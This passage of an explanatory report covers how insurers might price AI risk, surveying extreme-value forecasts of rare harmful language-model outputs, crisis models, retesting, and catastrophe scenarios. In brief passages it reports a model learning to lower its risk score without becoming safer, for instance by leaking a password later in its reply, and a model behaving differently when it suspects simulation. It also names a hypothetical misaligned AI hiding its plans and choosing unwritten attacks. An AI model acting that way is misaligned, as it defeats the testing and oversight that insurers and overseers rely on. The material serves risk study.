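The method uses only the largest losses, because ordinary losses reveal little about extreme ones. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that this leaves an effective sample much smaller than the full dataset. With k losses above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. If an insurer has 20 such losses and the true ξ is 0.5, its 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to 1.16, so the insurer could not rule out a firm upper limit on losses (ξ below 0) or an infinite average (ξ of 1 or more).

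For a changing risk, the modeller can let σ, ξ or the frequency of large losses vary with time or usage. The "1-in-200-year loss" then means a loss with a 0.5% chance of happening in one particular year, and it may be much larger the next year. But the modeller must also estimate the rate of change from the same few losses. If the excess over the threshold really doubles in a year, and the insurer has ten large losses from each year, the 95% interval for the growth runs from a fall of about 17% to nearly a fivefold rise, even with a fairly light tail (ξ = 0).

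### Forecasting failures from a small test

Testers can produce observations much faster than losses occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

A test usually records whether a model gave a harmful answer to each query. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the chance, p, that each query would produce one. Even if every answer in the test is harmless, some queries will have come closer to failure than others. The forecast has four steps:

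1. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each score.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one query in 100,000.

A straight line here means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose it halves each time, which is the same as taking the square root of p:

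| Number of queries | Highest chance of a harmful answer to any one query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (the test) | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 32% |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no harmful answers. But among 100,000 queries, the worst query would produce a harmful answer about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

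The average error was larger than these figures suggest, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But many of these misses involved tiny probabilities, and the average error in absolute terms was below 2 percentage points.

Most of the tests used a stand-in for harm, the probability that the model would write one particular sentence. In a smaller test that sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

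The forecast assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt or users who find new purposes for a model. Their largest deployments were also far below real scale, at most a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of queries a day.

### How the forecast has held up

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated p with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model would need. They made a deliberately unsafe version of each model, sampled its answers, and reweighted them by how likely the original model was to give them. The method requires access to the model's weights.

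They report accurate forecasts of the worst case on new queries, but the test was fairly easy. They split 7,725 queries at random and used 30% to forecast the other 70%, so the "deployment" set was only 2.3 times as large as the forecasting set. The queries were 25 rewordings each of 309 questions, so a random split would put versions of the same question in both sets.

The same study found that harmless rewording can change p by several orders of magnitude. For one question, the worst of the 25 rewordings raised the estimated chance that the small model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The tail can therefore depend heavily on how people phrase their questions.

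Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

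They identify two ways the forecast can be too low even if the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The true tail may curve away from the straight line, or the test may miss a rare kind of query that causes most of the harm. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts has only about a 13% chance of including one of these attacks, whereas the deployment of 891 prompts nearly always included at least one.

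The forecast became less accurate when the mix of queries changed. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attack and deployment contained the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that, in a large enough deployment, the worst cases from two sets of queries can differ by any amount even if the sets look almost identical by standard measures.

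Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast is accurate. This reduced the squared error about 60-fold in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. But they trained only small models and warn that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studied a different failure, in which a model uses excessive computing resources. Across ten open models and two frontier models, the estimated chance of severe cases varied substantially with the model and the mix of prompts. An insurer using such forecasts would need a recent sample of each customer's real queries, and would still be exposed to attackers who changed their queries.

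### Modelling a crisis and the response to it

A regime-switching model has two or more states, such as calm and crisis, with a loss rate for each and probabilities of moving between them. Suppose a portfolio has one loss a month in calm and 50 in a crisis. Each month, calm has a 1% chance of turning into crisis, and a crisis has a 25% chance of ending. The forecast for next month is 1.5 losses if the portfolio is calm now and 38 if it is in crisis, so the forecast can change faster than any smooth trend could.

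The drawback is that the modeller has to know what a crisis is like, but in this example an insurer that starts in a calm period has a 55% chance of seeing no crisis in five years.

Perrier's warehouse model also moves between states of failure. Perrier points out that AI could make small failures less likely while making the system more likely to jump straight from normal operation to a major failure. A company with few small failures would then have less warning of a large one.

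Boumezoued and colleagues added a second phase to their cyber model to represent an insurer's response to a wave of attacks. In their example, the insurer can help five policyholders a day, or 50 over ten days. Attacks exceed that capacity on the third day, and the insurer intervenes, which starts the second phase. New software flaws then no longer cause attacks, and the insurer can also reduce the background rate of attacks and the lingering effect of earlier ones.

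With the parameters fitted to 2021, the model gives an average of about 66 attacks over the ten days if nobody reacts. If the insurer halves both the background rate and the lingering effect, the average falls to about 32. With these reductions, the total is no more than 49 in 99.5% of simulations, so the insurer could cope.

However, about 20 of the 34 attacks avoided come from the assumption that new flaws stop mattering after the third day, and no insurer can make that happen. Boumezoued and colleagues fitted only the first phase to data and treated the second as a set of scenarios. They checked whether records of Log4j, a notorious flaw from 2021, could supply data for the second phase. The database had 30 attacks that used Log4j, but 14 of the records gave the victim only as multiple organisations, and none showed whether anyone was attacked again after patching.

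### Simulating the people and machines

An agent-based simulation models many individual decision-makers, each following a rule, instead of using an overall loss rate. It can therefore represent how they react to losses, to each other or to the risk estimate itself. These "agents" may be people, firms or AI systems.

Models of risks that trigger further events are hard to check, as an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 work on crowds shows. Suppose 100 funds use AI to trade, and each sells once a certain number of others have sold. The first fund needs no others to have sold, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. When the first fund sells, the second follows, then the third, until all 100 have sold. But if just one of these numbers changes, so that the second fund also waits for two others, only the first fund sells.

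The average threshold is almost the same in both markets, at 49.50 and 49.51, but one crashes and the other has only a single sale. The two markets would also produce identical data on days when no fund sells. Danielsson's simulation of forced selling had the same problem in its first six weeks. A modeller who tunes a simulation to match ordinary days may therefore have the wrong rules for a crisis.

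An advantage of simulating AI agents rather than people is that the modeller can run the real AI system instead of guessing the rules it follows. This removes some uncertainty, but only about the version tested, and the system may behave differently if its situation looks simulated. The modeller still has to invent rules for how the people around it behave. For now, such simulations are more useful for finding ways a crisis could unfold than for estimating how likely one is.

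### Testing again instead of forecasting

For pricing, Trout and colleagues propose the simpler approach of remeasuring each system's failure rate and usage often. They suggest rerunning technical tests about every quarter and doing a full audit once a year. Cloud companies and AI providers could automatically supply usage data, such as which model version a customer runs, which tools its agents call and how often the provider's filters block a request.

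This approach avoids most of the choices that cause problems in the other models. The insurer needs to know only the current failure rate, not why it is rising. Tests also provide enough data for frequent updates. If a system fails 1% of the time, 3,000 test tasks should produce about 30 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third.

The remaining error depends on how much the risk changes between tests. If the risk doubles every four months and each test measures it perfectly, the gap is as follows:

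| Time between tests | True risk just before the next test, compared with the estimate | Average over the period |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 8 times | 3.4 times |
| Three months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| One month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

Quarterly tests would keep the average error to about 30%, which the insurer could cover with a margin. But it would need to adjust the premium during the policy year, because a price fixed for twelve months would become outdated no matter how often it tested.

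Periodic tests can easily miss sudden changes. Suppose a faulty update makes losses 50 times as frequent for one week, about as long as OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use. The year's losses would nearly double, but a one-day test every quarter would have only about a 1 in 13 chance of falling in that week. The next test will probably show the usual failure rate, so the insurer will keep charging the same premium.

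Usage data could help insurers detect some sudden jumps in risk. An insurer that can see model versions could order a new test whenever a customer's provider changes the model. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecast to live queries, which might give warning as a model comes closer to a harmful answer. But version data would not reveal a new jailbreak, and some losses, such as PocketOS's deleted databases, happen too fast for anyone to respond.

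Separate tests also cannot show how many customers would fail together. Trout and colleagues' full pricing formula has a separate multiplier for these correlated losses, and they consider it the most uncertain part of the premium.

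## Estimating catastrophes that have never happened

Insurers can retest a customer's AI system every quarter, but they have no loss data for catastrophes that have never happened. For the largest AI risks, someone has to imagine a catastrophe and estimate how often it would occur and how much it would cost. These estimates can be useful, but the calculations tend to make them look more certain than they are.

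### What an empty record can tell

ChatGPT launched four years ago, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic. By the formula behind the rule of three, four years without such an event show only that its chance is probably below 53% a year. The chance could be one in a million. Showing directly that it is below 1% a year would take about 300 years without such a catastrophe, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

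Four years without a catastrophe should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The first forecast implies a 66% chance of four years without one, and the second implies a 99.6% chance. Someone who initially thought both forecasters equally likely to be right should, after four such years, give the second a 60% chance of being right. The record will never include human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

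Analysts also cannot name all the events that need a probability. Carpenter and colleagues contrast advanced AI with drug testing, where a company knows that a new drug might damage the liver and doctors know how to measure the damage, so the company mainly has to find out how often it occurs. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that God alone knows. A model fitted to past losses covers the first group and gives everything else a probability of zero. They call this mistake the "Lucretius problem", Nassim Taleb's name for assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

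### An imaginary bomb in Atlanta

Terrorism insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. According to the US law that set up a federal terrorism-insurance programme after September 2001 (reproduced by CustomsMobile), financial institutions lacked the information to make "statistically valid estimates" of the probability and cost of future attacks. The Treasury now asks insurers every year what they would lose in an invented attack, and each year's scenario has been new, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

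In one of these scenarios, a car bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023 and releases radioactive caesium. The Treasury specifies the amounts of explosive and caesium, the wind, and the neighbourhoods the caesium reaches, up to about 10 kilometres away. Each insurer then estimates its losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

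Insurers can answer because they know which buildings and employers they cover in that part of Atlanta. The answers are useful even though the bomb is imaginary. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, used three years of these scenarios to estimate how much of the losses the programme and policyholders would each bear.

In the Atlanta scenario, insurers estimate only their losses from the bomb, not how likely it is. Losses would be harder to estimate in an AI version. Insurers can identify the customers near a street corner, but few know which of their customers depend on a particular AI model.

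### From a story to a number

Carpenter and colleagues want to extend the exercise to AI and add the missing probabilities. They call the process "dark speculation", and it has five steps:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed story about a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
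3. The underwriters also keep track of real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
5. The agency publishes the story and the new total, then writes another story.

In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a poison and spreads it on the New York subway during the morning rush hour. The most useful stories include a point where someone could have prevented the disaster. In this one, the model's developer might have noticed the terrorist's questions. A story can therefore help identify a safeguard even if the underwriters' estimates turn out to be poor.

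The combined estimate has the same form as the mean of the compound Poisson model, with a second sum for imagined events:

Expected yearly loss = sum of λ·ξ over observed risks + sum of λ·ξ over imagined risks

λ is again the yearly number of events, and ξ here is the average loss. For an observed risk, λ is the number of past events divided by the years of observation. For an imagined risk, both numbers come from the underwriters.

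An analyst who skips the exercise will still think of some imagined risks. Let π be the share of each one that such an analyst takes into account. Compared with the full estimate, the analyst's total is off by

Bias = sum of (π − 1)·λ·ξ over imagined risks

This is negative whenever π is below 1. The table works through a case with invented numbers.

| Risk | Frequency | Average loss | Expected yearly loss | Share the analyst counts (π) | Amount the analyst counts |
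|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incidents (observed) | 20 a year | $20 million | $400 million | All | $400 million |
| Faulty update at a model provider | Once in 50 years | $10 billion | $200 million | 50% | $100 million |
| Attack on the power grid | Once in 500 years | $200 billion | $400 million | 25% | $100 million |
| Engineered pandemic | Once in 10,000 years | $10 trillion | $1,000 million | 10% | $100 million |
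| Total | | | $2,000 million | | $700 million |

The bias is −$1,300 million, so the analyst misses about two-thirds of the total.

### How much the formula proves

"Bias" here means the difference from the underwriters' estimate, not from the truth. The formula shows that leaving some positive numbers out of a sum makes it smaller, which would be true even if the underwriters had invented the numbers. In the example, the analyst who skipped the exercise would be closer to the truth if the underwriters had overestimated the imagined losses by more than about 70%.

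Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes by the underwriters, but they assume that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero. Under that assumption, errors make the total less certain without pushing it up or down. This would be reasonable if each underwriter erred independently, but the errors would not cancel if they all relied on the same alarming report.

The pandemic is the rarest risk, but it accounts for half of the $2 billion total. If the underwriters had estimated that it would happen once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000, the total would be $11 billion. No record could show which frequency was right, and few people have reliable intuitions about the difference.

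It is also unclear which event the probability describes. The chance of a bomb at that exact corner at that time is practically zero, so an underwriter has to estimate the frequency of similar events. If fifty cities are equally likely targets, an attack on any of them is fifty times as likely as an attack on Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues ask how much detail an underwriter needs but don't answer. Their formulas are also inconsistent. One adds the losses from several stories about the same kind of risk, and another averages them. If three stories each have a one in 10,000 chance, adding gives three in 10,000 and averaging gives one in 10,000.

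### Constant rates and separate risks

The basic form of dark speculation assumes that each kind of catastrophe occurs at a constant rate and independently of the other kinds. These are two of the assumptions that AI seems to break.

As with the thousand deployments, correlation leaves the expected loss unchanged but can make the worst years much worse. Suppose a grid failure and a financial collapse each have a chance of one in 500 a year and would each cost $200 billion. Their combined expected loss is $800 million a year however they are related. If they are independent, both happen in the same year about once in 250,000 years. If half of all grid failures set off a financial collapse, both happen about once in 1,000 years. Underwriters who considered each story separately might also leave out the financial collapses that grid failures cause, which would make their expected loss too low.

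Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real catastrophes can cascade and that attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new exploit. They say the model could be modified to include both effects, and that speculation would still be worthwhile. They are probably right about the stories, which can easily describe one disaster causing another, but the modified model does not exist yet.

They also give a reason to keep constant rates. An AI system secretly planning to cause harm would avoid giving warning signs, so its actions might look random from outside. But such a system would presumably wait for a good opportunity. If AI systems gain more access and ability each year, the rate should rise, even if the exact date is unpredictable.

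An extension of the model handles new risks by giving each one its own starting date. If a risk has existed for two years and caused four events, its estimated rate is two a year, even if the insurer's records go back ten years. Averaging over all ten years would give a rate of 0.4 a year. The extension therefore improves estimates for risks that appear suddenly, such as those from a new kind of AI agent.

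After its starting date, however, each risk again has a constant rate, so the extension can't represent a known risk that becomes more dangerous. If events have doubled every four months since the risk appeared two years ago, and continue to, next year's rate will be about 14 times the constant-rate estimate. The extension also allows for an analyst who skips the exercise to get better at noticing imagined risks over time, which makes speculation most valuable early on.

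The exercise could change the risks. Carpenter and colleagues note that criminals might learn from the published stories, and that a misaligned AI system might choose an attack that nobody had written about. They suggest keeping some stories private, although this would make the estimates harder for outsiders to check.

### Breaking an attack into steps

The probability of a whole catastrophe is hard to estimate directly, so other methods divide the catastrophe into steps. In probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed largely for nuclear reactors, an analyst starts with an event such as a broken pipe, lists the safeguards that would have to fail for it to cause a disaster, and estimates the chance of each failure. For AI, the first event might be an attacker gaining access to a capable model, and the safeguards might include the model's refusals and the victim's security team.

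A Bayesian network also uses probabilities for each step, but lets them depend on one another. In an invented example, attackers attempt 20 attacks a year on a power company and use a capable AI model in half of them.

| Step | Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the company's network | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Reach the control systems | 5% | 15% | 10% |
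| Cause a blackout | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.65% |

The network's output is 20 × 0.65%, or 0.13 blackouts a year, about one every eight years. If a blackout costs $1 billion, the expected loss is $130 million a year. An analyst who multiplied the three averages would get 0.45% per attempt, or about one blackout every 11 years. This underestimates the risk because AI helps with every step, so an attacker who succeeds at the first is more likely to succeed at the others. A probabilistic risk assessment can include such shared causes, for instance with a beta factor, but the analyst has to remember to add them.

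The network can also update its estimates as evidence arrives. Once an intruder is known to be inside, the chance that the attacker is using AI rises from 50% to 67%, and the chance of a blackout rises from 0.65% to 2.2%.

Both methods still require guesses. If each of the three probabilities with AI could be half or double the figure in the table, an AI-assisted attack could succeed anywhere from 0.15% to 9.6% of the time. Dividing the problem into steps makes disagreements easier to locate, since a security expert can dispute the 15% without judging the chance of a blackout. The estimate can still be badly wrong if the list of steps is incomplete. The 1970s US government report that greatly underestimated the risk of nuclear accidents used an early assessment of this kind.

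Causal-pathway models trace how a catastrophe could happen without assigning probabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six catastrophic risks, each as a hazard that leads to an event and then to a consequence. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant abilities, the event is a release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For the power company, the output would be a diagram of the attack showing where someone could interrupt it.

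Insurers cannot use such a diagram to set a premium, but it avoids giving a false impression of precision. It still contains judgements that matter. For example, Chin classifies weapons attacks as linear risks with first-order effects, meaning that harm follows directly from the attack. Yet an attack can do most of its economic damage through people's reactions, as in September 2001.

### Scenarios that insurers can use

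A story about an AI disaster does not tell an insurer how much capital to hold. Trout and colleagues want risk modellers and regulators to write AI scenarios that also specify:

- the event that counts as the disaster, such as a 12-hour outage at one model provider
- the probable maximum loss, and the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years
- how the loss spreads from one policyholder or type of policy to others
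- the point at which reinsurance starts to pay, and how much capital the insurer would use up

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers. In the scenario, 30% of them use the provider that fails, half of those have no working backup, and those without one claim an average of $1 million each. The loss is $1.5 billion. If reinsurance pays for losses between $500 million and $1.1 billion, the insurer must pay the remaining $900 million itself. The insurer can calculate this without knowing how likely the outage is, but it needs to know which provider each customer uses.

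The best models for such scenarios come from cyber risk. In *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario*, Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues (2014) at Cambridge University's Centre for Risk Studies imagined a database company called Sybil with half the world market. A malicious employee hides code in a routine upgrade, and the code introduces small errors into customers' data and backups for 15 months before anyone discovers it. People then lose trust in computers generally. The researchers estimated that the world would lose $4.5 trillion of output over five years, or $15 trillion in the most extreme version.

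A modern AI model would fit easily into Sybil's place. If a widely used model made small, plausible mistakes, they could also go unnoticed for months, and by then its customers might have saved them in their records.

### From $100 billion to trillions

Trout and colleagues claim that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. They cite the Sybil study and *Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015), also produced with the Cambridge centre. *Business Blackout* describes a scenario in which hackers cut power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. It estimates the total cost to the US economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

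Neither study directly supports the claim. The Sybil figures are global and depend on cuts to productivity, confidence and consumption that the researchers chose as inputs to an economic model. The model calculates what a loss of confidence would cost, but it is no evidence that confidence would collapse. The blackout study covers the United States, but even its most extreme total is well short of several trillion dollars. That total already includes indirect losses through supply chains, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals potentially catastrophic impact* (2015).

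Other scenarios and real events give a wide range of totals.

| Event | Total loss | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout of August 2003 (real) | $7–10 billion | United States and Canada |
| Malware that spreads by email | $85–193 billion | World |
| Attacks of September 2001 (real) | About $150 billion | United States |
| Cyberattack on the power grid | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | United States |
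| Cyberattack on a major payment system | $3.5 trillion | World |
| Sybil | $4.5–15 trillion | World |

The figure for 2003 comes from the law firm Locke Lord (2015), the malware figure from Professional Security, and the payment-system figure from Lloyd's (2024). The Cambridge centre worked on all four imaginary scenarios. The 2003 blackout affected 50 million people, many for two days, and cost at most $200 per person, while the imaginary blackout costs about $2,600 per person. Longer outages could explain much of the gap, but it shows how far a scenario can exceed anything on record.

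The attacks of September 2001 are the best real comparison, because Trout and colleagues use them as their precedent. Total losses from the attacks were about 2.7 times the direct losses of $56 billion. The same multiple would turn $100 billion in direct losses into a total of $270 billion, while a total of $3 trillion would need a multiple of 30.

Trout and colleagues' partial answer is that the government stepped in after 2001 and the damage might otherwise have been much worse. They also point out that AI is far more important to the US economy than the industries that suffered most then. By their figures, AI investment added more than one percentage point to growth in 2025, and technology companies are expected to spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure. In a $30 trillion economy, losing $3 trillion over five years means output is 2% below forecast each year. A disaster that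 ended the AI boom could plausibly cause a loss of that size.

But if the boom is a bubble, as Trout and colleagues think it may be, much of that output would have disappeared anyway, and the disaster would have affected the timing of the loss more than its size. Some of the money would also go to other investments. And insurers can suddenly withdraw only cover they still provide, so as more of them exclude AI, more companies will be uninsured when a disaster happens, but it will shock the insurance market less.

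The claim could be true, but it is speculative because nearly all of the estimated loss depends on how investors, insurers and customers would react. The cited studies assume those reactions.

### Using scenarios without probabilities

The most common objection to all these methods is that they turn guesses into precise numbers. Ruffle and colleagues chose the Sybil scenario to represent a disaster with a chance of about one in 100 a year. They relied on expert opinion and say that they did not determine the figure rigorously.

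A stress test does not need an estimate of how likely the scenario is. An insurer with $2 billion of capital would fail in a scenario that cost it $5 billion, whether the chance of that scenario was one in 50 or one in 5,000. Ruffle and colleagues think the exact losses matter less than having managers work through what they would do. This is a good reason to run the exercise, but a company must still decide how much to spend on prevention, and it cannot protect itself against every disaster someone can describe.

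For that decision, a rough probability may be enough. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would prevent a loss of $20 billion. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of the disaster is above one in 400. People who disagree about whether the chance is one in 20 or one in 200 can still agree to buy it.

Invented probabilities are also easier to check as a group. The Cambridge centre lists more than 50 kinds of shock, and suggests that each has about a one in 100 chance each year of causing serious disruption somewhere. If so, such a disruption should happen every two years on average. Ten years without one would be strong evidence that the probabilities were too high overall, but almost no evidence about any particular one.

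### Blind spots

Experts may all miss the same catastrophe, so Carpenter and colleagues recommend varied teams and outside checks on how the teams choose their stories. They also suggest using AI, which could produce many more stories. But different AI models tend to make the same forecasting errors, so a hundred stories from several models may contain fewer independent ideas than they seem to.

We can estimate how many catastrophes a list has missed by comparing it with a second list. Suppose two teams work separately, one lists 40 catastrophes and the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's catastrophes. If it also found half of all catastrophes, there are 60 in total, of which the teams have listed 50 and missed 10. But this works only if the teams think independently. If they have read the same books, their lists will overlap more, and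 the estimate of what they missed will be low even if they have missed many.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation is better than none, provided it keeps producing new scenarios. New scenarios improve the list by making it longer, but a few exaggerated ones could make the estimate of total risk worse. Carpenter and colleagues hope to prevent this by keeping the people who write the scenarios separate from the underwriters, who can give a frightening scenario a very low probability. They also warn governments against imposing the strictest rules merely because someone has imagined a scenario in which the world ends.

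A long list of scenarios can also make people forget what is not on it, a concern Carpenter and colleagues raise in a footnote. An analyst who has studied many catastrophes may become overconfident, while one who has studied none might assume that the unknown risks are very large. An insurer could guard against this by holding some capital for unlisted events.

An insurer would have little evidence for deciding how much to allow for AI catastrophes that have never happened, but it could at least record how often incidents surprised it. Suppose that in January it listed the serious AI incidents it expected that year, and by December ten had occurred, four of which were not on the list. It would then know that its list was far from complete. However, small surprises may be a poor guide to large ones, and the insurer would learn very little from a quiet year with no surprises.
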